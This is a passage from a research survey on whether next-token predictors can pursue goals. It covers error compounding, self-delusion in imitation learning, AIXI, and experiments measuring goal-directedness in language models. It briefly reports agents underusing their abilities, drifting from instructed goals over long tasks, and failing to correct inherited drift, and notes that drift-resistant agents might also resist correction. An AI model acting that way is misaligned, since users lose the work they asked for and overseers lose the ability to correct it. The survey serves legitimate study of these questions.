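The closest thing to a proof of LeCun's claim comes from Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The measure of success is the probability $F$ that the model's output stays within some tolerance of a reference answer. If every token has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of exceeding that tolerance on its own, then for a text of $n$ tokens

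$$F\le\gamma(n)\,e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The factor $\gamma(n)$ is at most one, and it is smaller when minor deviations accumulate and use up the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit at 1,000 tokens is 37% or less, which matches LeCun's figure. The proof doesn't assume that errors are independent, and the measure can ignore wording differences that don't change the meaning.

However, Majumdar assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference answer, so later tokens can't undo a mistake. The theorem also assumes that the risk never falls below $\varepsilon$. Together, these assumptions make exponential decline almost inevitable, but LeCun's critics deny both.

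The assumption that mistakes last doesn't fit one of Majumdar's own examples, which measures the distance between two programs by counting failed tests. A later line can replace a faulty function and make those tests pass. The assumption fits better when the model has to match an exact text or when its output has immediate effects.

Majumdar also considers a perfect checker that inspects the text as the model writes and replaces a flawed beginning with a good one. In the theorem, the checker can raise $\gamma$ but does not remove the factor $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the checker could also undo errors that exceed the tolerance, the theorem's assumption that mistakes last would no longer hold.

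Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse checkers that make mistakes. The model attempts each step up to $R$ times and keeps the first result that passes the check. If the check rejects at most a share $\rho$ of attempts, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted results are wrong, the model completes all $N$ steps correctly with a probability of at least

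$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N.$$

In their hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all attempts, the model has 12 tries at each step, and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The guaranteed chance of success over 100 steps is then above 95%, and the model needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Over 10,000 steps, the guaranteed chance falls to about 1%. Unlimited retries would raise it only to 14%, because they don't correct wrong results that the check has already accepted.

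If a task has twice as many steps, the share of accepted results that are wrong has to fall by roughly half to keep the same guarantee. A formal proof checker can come close to meeting this requirement, but a second language model reading an essay probably can't. Liu and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and that a system that can repair errors after accepting them can do better. Their experiments used a different procedure and don't directly test the guarantee.

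### What METR's time horizons add

Tests on real tasks give a better idea of how far errors limit current systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is over 270 times GPT-4's.

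The last figure is a lower bound, and METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction METR published in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In June, METR released further figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

This growth doesn't refute LeCun's formula, because it compares different models, while the formula describes what happens to one model as its task gets longer. Suppose a model runs a constant risk of ruining the task for every minute that a person would need. If its horizon is $H$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability

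$$2^{-t/H}.$$

A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes would almost never complete a one-hour task. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete one 96% of the time, but would complete a 64-hour task only 6% of the time. Both models follow LeCun's exponential curve, but the second has a lower error rate. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun says that training can make $e$ smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

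The growth does weaken his practical conclusion. If a 16-hour task took 100,000 tokens, a model that succeeded half the time could make only about seven irreparable errors per million tokens. A model with an error rate that low can do a great deal of useful work, even if its success rate eventually declines exponentially. The formula alone doesn't show how much lower the error rate can go.

Researchers need a model's success rates at several task lengths to see how its reliability falls as tasks get longer. If the risk per minute were constant, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. A clear departure from this pattern would be evidence against a constant risk, but even a perfect match wouldn't prove that small errors accumulate, because tasks that take people longer may also require harder ideas.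 *The Architecture of Errors* makes a related point about METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, in which success declines with the logarithm of human working time, not with the number of tokens.

Miranda proposes a more direct test, measuring how often a language model succeeds at different output lengths when a strict checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, can reject bad steps. The results would show whether LeCun's formula or the model with repair fits better. Miranda describes the test but reports no results. To isolate the effect of length, the longer tasks would need to have more steps of the same difficulty. The path-star mazes wouldn't be suitable, because the models typically failed at the first step.

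## Can a model trained to predict actions be used to choose them?

A model can predict every step of an expert's work correctly and still do badly when it takes the expert's place. For example, a lost traveller who sees a local walk briskly to the left at a junction can infer that the station is probably on the left, but she can't infer that from her own random left turn. A model trained on records of experts learns to infer what they knew from what they did, and it can go wrong by drawing the same inference from its own guesses.

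### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest example. A prize is placed in one of two boxes with equal probability, and a frog in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find a prize.

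Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It samples from its prediction of the expert and picks, say, box 1. If it treats this choice as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{open 1})=\frac{\frac12\times 1}{\frac12\times 1+\frac12\times 0}=1.$$

The same happens with box 2, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

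The false certainty is harmless here because the model has no decisions left to make. It would matter if the model could give up a tenth of the prize to look inside the boxes before choosing. Looking first would yield 0.9 of a prize and guessing would yield 0.5 on average, but a model with this false certainty would assign guessing a value of 1 and so wouldn't look.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which causal theorists write as $do(a)$. The expert's knowledge of the prize caused the expert's choice, but nothing about the prize caused the model's choice. The choice therefore carries no evidence about the prize, whose chance of being in box 1 stays at one half. The predicted chance of success is then

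$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(\text{open 1}))=\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=\tfrac12.$$

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. For a hidden fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and an observed result $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The intervention only removes the middle factor, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$.

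That factor can outweigh the evidence from results. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, and then plays one of them, should update as follows.

| Result of the first play | Chance that this machine is the best, if the model treats its choice as the expert's | If it treats its choice as an intervention |
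|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

The deluded model becomes more confident in the machine even when it pays nothing. In one example run, such a model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and got five payouts. In all three runs with interventions, the model tried several machines and mostly played the best one by the end.

### Which training removes the delusion

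A model can't learn this distinction from the expert's records alone, however many there are, because every recorded action came from someone who knew the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure called counterfactual teaching, in which only the expert sees where the prize is. The model predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction, and sees the result. The expert then reveals the right choice, and training adjusts the model to make that choice more probable. The history now contains the model's own actions, which are uncorrelated with the prize's location because the model chose them without seeing it. The model therefore learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

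The training still rewards accurate prediction; only the source of the data has changed. But the procedure requires an expert to be available throughout training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to get the same result from recorded demonstrations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes later methods, which make assumptions about what the expert knew and how the hidden facts affect events.

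Hidden information can also lead an imitator to respond to the wrong cue. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of an expert who turns right because of an eastward gust that also moves a compass needle. An imitator that can see the compass but can't detect the wind learns to turn right whenever the needle points east. Treating the imitator's past actions as interventions wouldn't correct this error, because the error is about what the expert was responding to.

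Self-delusion plausibly occurs when language models make things up. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can't identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence and bases later text on it. The problem is small if the hidden facts are easy to infer from other text, such as the paper's title page in the prompt.

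Douglas and colleagues tested the effect of further training using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to predict success after their moves. It had no way to determine the five varying settings, but it predicted success after its own moves too. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. A measure of the gap between its forecasts and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. This further training required no expert, only a record of whether each attempt had worked.

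Chatbots get some training of this kind when developers use reinforcement learning on their outputs. But the same weights also have to predict other people's text, so a model has to distinguish its own actions from theirs. Suppose half of its box games come from the expert and half from its own blind choices. If it can't distinguish them, its most accurate prediction is a 75% chance of a prize, which is wrong for both kinds of game.

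Evidence suggests that post-trained models register this difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read each other's answers to the same prompts. Each model predicted most confidently when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such effect. In OLMo-3, an open model with checkpoints from several stages of training, the effect appeared after supervised training on example answers and grew with later reinforcement learning. A model therefore doesn't need to be trained on its own outputs to recognize them.

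A model that recognises its own text may still be prone to self-delusion. It could use the recognition to discount what it has just written, but we would also expect a deluded model to be more confident after its own words. G. and Lindsey didn't test which of these happens.

### A good move that predicts a bad result

A model can also choose badly when nothing about the environment is hidden. The most direct way to get good play from a predictor is to have it predict what a player would do in a game that the player goes on to win. Douglas and colleagues show that this method can favour cautious moves because of how players behaved in the recorded games.

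In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all others lose. The best strategy is obviously to play three diamonds, but suppose the recorded players chose at random. Only a quarter of those who started with a diamond went on to play two more, so they won less often than those who started with a heart. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond was

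$$\frac{\frac12\times\frac14}{\frac12\times\frac14+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac13.$$

A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because after a diamond the same model would always play two more diamonds and win. It chooses its first move as if a much worse player would make the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

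More data from the same players can't help, because the prediction is already exactly right for them. Training on the model's own winning games does help, because those games show what happens when a player starts with a diamond and continues well. Each repetition of this step doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded players | 50% | 37.5% |
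| Model asked to play like a winner | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal strategy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the game has a fixed length and ends in a win or a loss, and the original model gives every action some chance in every situation. The last condition matters because training on wins can't reinforce a move that never occurs. The theorem also assumes exact learning in every round.

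One test of the idea used a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. The model played against an opponent that moved at random, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. When it moved first, it averaged 0.57 with no instruction to win and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

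The improvement fits the theory, but its cause is less certain. When the model moved first, a measure of incoherence, which compares its play when asked to win with its ordinary play, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit. But two rounds of training don't show that reduced incoherence caused the better play, and neither experiment involved a full-scale language model.

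### Predicting the opponent instead

Both problems arise because the model predicts the actions of the player it is supposed to replace. The model could instead predict the opponent's actions, and a separate rule could choose the best reply. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works against an opponent who is trying to make the predictor fail.

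Regret measures how much better, on average per round, a player would have done by always taking the single action that turned out best. Suppose a player guesses 100 bits, of which 70 turn out to be 0, and gets 60 right. Always guessing 0 would have got 70 right, so the regret is 0.1. A method has low regret if this figure approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

If the opponent's moves come from the distribution that the model has learned, the best reply to its prediction does at least as well on average as any fixed action. But suppose the player has to guess whether the opponent will play 0 or 1, and the opponent knows the model. The opponent can then play 1 whenever the player is about to guess 0, and vice versa. The player never scores, while one of the two fixed guesses would have been right at least half the time, so the average regret per round is at least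 0.5. No deterministic rule for guessing can avoid this.

Adding some randomness to the reply makes low regret possible, but only with a suitable model, such as one that predicts each move in proportion to how often the opponent has played it so far. A model that keeps predicting 0 against an opponent who only plays 1 will keep losing.

Mohri and colleagues prove that if the context is unbounded, any predictor can be made safe in this sense with very little change. The modified model follows the original until its regret exceeds a set threshold, and then switches to counting the opponent's past moves. On the sequences that the original model expects, this switch almost never happens. With $|A|$ possible actions and $T$ rounds, the probabilities that the two models give to any set of sequences differ by at most

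$$|A|\,T^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much evidence the switch requires. For two actions, 1,000 rounds and $\alpha=1$, that is 0.002. The worst-case regret still approaches zero as the game gets longer, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors.

When a model's context is bounded, it may not be possible to find a similar model with low regret. Mohri and colleagues construct a model whose context window is half as long as the game, and prove that every model with the same window either differs from it by at least 1/24 or has a regret of at least 1/24 against some opponent.

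A two-bit window shows why. Suppose the original model expects 1 after 00 or 01, and 0 after 11 or 10, while a contrary opponent always plays the opposite. If the first two bits are random, all four windows are equally common under both rules, so the current window doesn't reveal which rule the opponent is following. A model that sticks to the original rule does very badly against the contrary opponent, and a model that hedges no longer predicts like the original.

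A third bit would reveal the answer, since 001 fits the original rule and 000 fits the contrary one. More generally, Mohri and colleagues prove that a longer window makes the repair possible, and that the regret falls roughly as one over the square root of the added length. Some models with the original window also have low regret, but they may have to predict quite differently from the given predictor. The theorem therefore limits how safe a given predictor can be made without adding memory, but it doesn't rule out a model with a bounded window that chooses well.

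In an experiment with a small transformer and sequences of 1,024 bits, the modified model's regret was near or below zero on all eight test distributions. It also kept the original's advantage on the data the original was trained for. Its individual predictions differed from the original's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original trained from different random starting points. Over whole sequences, the modified model differed from the original by 0.76, far more than the tiny distance in the theorem, though the two copies also differed by 0.42.

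Low regret is also a modest standard for an agent. Regret compares the player's results with those of a fixed action played against the same sequence of opponent moves, so it doesn't account for how a different action might have changed the opponent's later moves.

### Prediction joined to search

An agent that pursues a goal in a world that reacts to its actions has to compare the consequences of different plans. The predictor trained on random card players already contains the necessary information, since it gives three diamonds a 100% chance of winning. A program that queried it on all eight sequences and picked the best would play perfectly without retraining the predictor.

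The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed this combination into a general theory. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent called AIXI, which joins a universal method of sequence prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, to the standard theory of rational decisions. At step $k$ of a task that ends at step $m$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

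The last sum is the predictor, which covers every program $q$ that outputs the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The rest of the formula is the search, which selects the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over possible results and calculated as if the agent will also choose the best action at each later step.

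There is a strong theoretical case that a predictor can be used to choose actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that Solomonoff's method converges rapidly to the true probabilities of the next observation whenever any computable probability distribution generates the sequence. AIXI adds only actions and a search for reward to this method. In this theory, pursuing a goal requires only prediction, search and some measure of success.

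AIXI also avoids self-delusion because its programs take its actions as inputs and don't predict them. Search alone wouldn't prevent self-delusion. If a planner used the predictor trained on the box expert to evaluate each box in turn, the predictor would predict with certainty each time that the box contained the prize.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else and therefore treats them as evidence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, its predictor fails to learn an environment that just repeats each action back. An adversary chooses those sequences, and it is unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

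An agent's own choice is sometimes evidence about hidden facts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers two identical agents that each choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting if the other's choice is fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because the agents are copies, one that cooperates has good reason to expect the other to do the same. In the box game, by contrast, nothing connects the model's guess to the location of the prize. The rule that one's own actions carry no evidence about hidden facts therefore holds only when the action and the fact have no common cause.

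Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its predictor exactly. Hutter calls this the theory's major drawback, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". That paper described AIXI's actions as computable in the limit, meaning that some program's successive outputs would eventually settle on the right action, though nobody could tell when. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that this is false in general, but true of a version whose expected reward is within a chosen small amount of the best possible. Search also takes a lot of computation with an ordinary predictor. With ten possible actions and ten possible results per step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering $10^{40}$ futures.

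### Imitation or prediction

Self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence are failures of imitation. Both occur when predictions that are right for the recorded players are applied to a player with different knowledge or skill. Training a model on its own interactions can remove both errors while keeping prediction as the objective. Base models have had no such training, so the bridging premise that a predictor makes a poor agent is somewhat plausible for them, especially where experts relied on information the model lacks.

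*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models trained only by imitation on recorded data can learn to experiment and then use the results when they have to act for themselves. Experimenting helps with self-delusion because an experiment's result is evidence even when the model's choice to run it isn't. According to the paper, active training would probably still produce more robust strategies.

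The model in the regret results doesn't imitate anyone, so these results concern prediction itself. A predictor's accuracy on its training distribution does not protect it against an opponent who departs from that distribution, and a short context window can hide the departure. But a player without a predictor would face the same opponents, and randomness and enough memory are sufficient to keep regret low.

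## How is goal-directed behaviour tested in language models?

In theory a predictor can choose actions well, but only experiments can show whether actual language models pursue goals. Most of these experiments build on what Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, predicting behaviour from the laws of physics and what the observer knows about how the system is made.

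Some systems suit one stance much better than the other. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it gets too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. Their third example is AlphaGo's policy network, which gives each possible move a probability and plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A language model also turns an input into probabilities, but the AlphaGo example shows that this alone doesn't make the intentional stance useless.

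### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the stances into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The "device" explanation is a table of reactions, with a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and whatever is directly in front of it. The "agent" explanation is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

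$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}.$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many versions of the explanation, such as different tables or balloons. An explanation that could fit almost any path therefore gains little support from fitting this one.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
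|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it leads to is hard to reach, and few sets of simple reactions would take the triangle there. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A device explained this path better than an agent with a single fixed goal did, but an agent that could switch goals explained it much better than either.

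The device and the agent in this test are both Markov models, so finding out that a system is Markov doesn't favour either explanation.

The odds depend on which devices the observer considers. A table with an entry for every square of the grid could reproduce any direct route to a balloon, and on that grid an observer could not tell it from an agent. Moving the balloon would show the difference, as moving the goal did for the two walkers in the corridor.

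### A score for a named goal

The measure that gave the cheese-seeking mouse 0.19 also applies to longer tasks. For a series of decisions in a fully visible environment, MacDermott and colleagues define the score of a behaviour $\pi$ for a goal $U$ as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In situation $s_t$, the system makes decision $d_t$ from $n_t$ options. $\pi_\beta$ is a hypothetical policy that pursues the goal but is otherwise as random as its level of success allows. At $\beta=0$ it chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more reliably. Taking the maximum over $\beta$ selects the level of competence that best fits the system's behaviour, so a system can score above zero without being good at achieving the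 goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest of four flights, and it does so 70% of the time. Count the cheapest flight as 1 and the others as 0. The imagined pursuer then picks the cheapest with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)$, which is 0.7 when $e^\beta=7$, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The score is

$$0.7\log 0.7+0.3\log 0.1-\log\tfrac14\approx 0.45.$$

An agent that always booked the cheapest flight would score 1.39, and one that chose at random would score zero.

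Success at an easy task gets a lower score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated a walker heading for a goal beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes blew it off course. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, a perfect walker's score fell, because more ways of walking would have reached the goal.

The choice of outcome matters even more for language models. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing that. For example, a program that always prints "hello" is perfectly directed at printing "hello". MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The outcome has to be something that the text brings about, such as a booked flight, and the investigator has to be able to try other behaviours in the same environment. A system with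 a low score may still be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A beginner at chess may try as hard to win as a grandmaster. Any measure based on success will rate the beginner lower, although the difference is one of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove skill from the comparison. They define goal-directedness as

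$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random actions}}{\text{best result possible with the model's abilities}-\text{result of random actions}}.$$

In one task, Everitt and colleagues give the model three to five blocks and ask it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For a 9 cm block that is 0.9 cm, and averaging nine measurements would reduce it to 0.3 cm. The researchers also test how well the model measures blocks when that is its only task. They then simulate a player that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated player's 16.8 cm and the model's 16.2 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

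The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. None clearly used its full abilities on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again but added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower.

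Models did better when they were given the block heights in advance and only had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. Several used their full abilities on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored very high on building the two towers when the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others here, even though they built almost perfectly when building was the only task.

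To test whether the larger task's longer context caused the poor measuring, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so length was not the main cause. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

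The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model, though it is less clear what. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be serving that aim at the expense of the user's. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim only to measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt. All eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. Still, if language models could not pursue goals, their scores should have been near zero, which is not what the study found.

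### Looking for the goal inside the network

A model that moves in the wrong direction may have no goal, or it may have misjudged where the goal is. To tell these apart, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with information decoded from its activations.

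The model was given a map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open floors to full mazes. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, and on the largest, 79%. With no walls it made no mistakes, but in full mazes only 67% of its moves were optimal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that always moved right would have failed some of these checks.

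The model also handled a goal with an intermediate step. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves in that grid, and three quarters of them were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in a game, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't fully override this association. If so, a tendency in the model's weights competed with the goal in its context.

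To reconstruct the model's own map of the grid, the researchers trained a small network to predict each square's contents from the model's activations. Before the model started its written reasoning, the network identified about 75% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the goal's position were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. After the reasoning, the share of squares identified correctly fell to 60%, but accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The model may therefore have replaced information about the map with information about what to do.

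On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one leads closer to the goal. The decoded map also fit the model's moves slightly less well overall, with about 83% of moves optimal on the decoded map, compared with 87% on the real grid.

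A decoder could also recover plans, but only roughly. When it predicted the next five moves at once, it got all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak comparison because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction, and a decoder could exploit this without finding any plan.

As with the rhyming couplets, finding information in the activations doesn't establish that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at a single layer, in the positions where they had decoded the map, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers intervened at every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the chosen move. The study is therefore good evidence that the model represents where the goal is, but much weaker evidence that this particular representation guides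 its moves.

### Does an agent keep its goal over a long task?

These grids fit easily into a context window. If a bounded window prevents a model from pursuing goals, the failure should appear in long tasks, where researchers look for "goal drift", a gradual departure from the instructed goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens. It compared agents with a neutral baseline after the agents had encountered competing goals or had pursued another goal as a means to the original one. All the agents drifted more in tasks where they had to keep adapting for a long time and something in the environment pushed them to change course.

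The report links such drift to a growing tendency to match patterns as the context fills up. This can happen while the instructions are still in the context window, whereas the window's limit would explain the drift if they had dropped out. An agent that has made fifty similar decisions has fifty examples of what comes next in its context and only one statement of its goal. If so, the cause is closer to next-token training than to the finite number of states. Repetition loops in small models have a similar cause.

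*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents trade stocks for a fictional hedge fund, with instructions to maximise profits. Recent agents held to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. However, when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often failed to correct course.

This is roughly how a system would behave if it treated the actions in its context as evidence about how to act, as the self-deluded predictors in the box game did. A more charitable reading is that the agent acted like a trader who takes over a colleague's accounts and assumes the odd trades had a reason behind them. On either reading, the agent's goal depends on its recent history as well as its instructions, which is a practical problem when a company hands a task from one model to another.

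Less goal drift doesn't always make an agent safer. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to hold on to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation, and an agent that resists pressure to change course may also resist attempts to correct it.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its behaviour fits all three descriptions.

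An experimenter can often tell such descriptions apart by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with olives. But this only works for alternatives that someone has thought of, so the result still depends on which candidate goals were considered.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese, where no strategy gets more cheese than wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse zero on this grid. This seems right if one treats the score as a measure of evidence, as they recommend, because nobody can learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it where there is none.

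Testing is harder when two mice compete for the same cheese. What each mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. A tester can treat the second mouse as part of the environment and measure how the first responds to it, but the score may no longer apply once the second mouse changes its strategy. This matters because real agents increasingly work alongside other agents and people.

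Rajcic and Søgaard support their objection to looking inside a network with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in so many ways that there is no common trace to find. But Arghal and colleagues looked at activations within a single network, where the same internal code applies from one grid to the next, so the failure with raw weights across many networks isn't evidence against their method.

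In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a more basic problem, which is identifying what has the goal. To attribute goals to an agent, an observer has to be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it again later. Perrier and Bennett argue that this is difficult with language models, which keep no record between calls, respond partly at random, can change their answer when a prompt is reworded slightly, and interact with the world only through text. Two agents can also share one model and parts of the same memory.

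Most of these features make goals harder to maintain but don't rule them out. Random choice lowers a score, but the agent that books the cheapest flight 70% of the time is still far from indifferent to price. Testers can measure sensitivity to wording by rewording the instructions. An agent can try to win through text alone, as people do when they play chess by post. The model by itself lacks a lasting record, but the natural candidate for an agent is the whole system of model, instructions and stored memory, which does have a lasting state.

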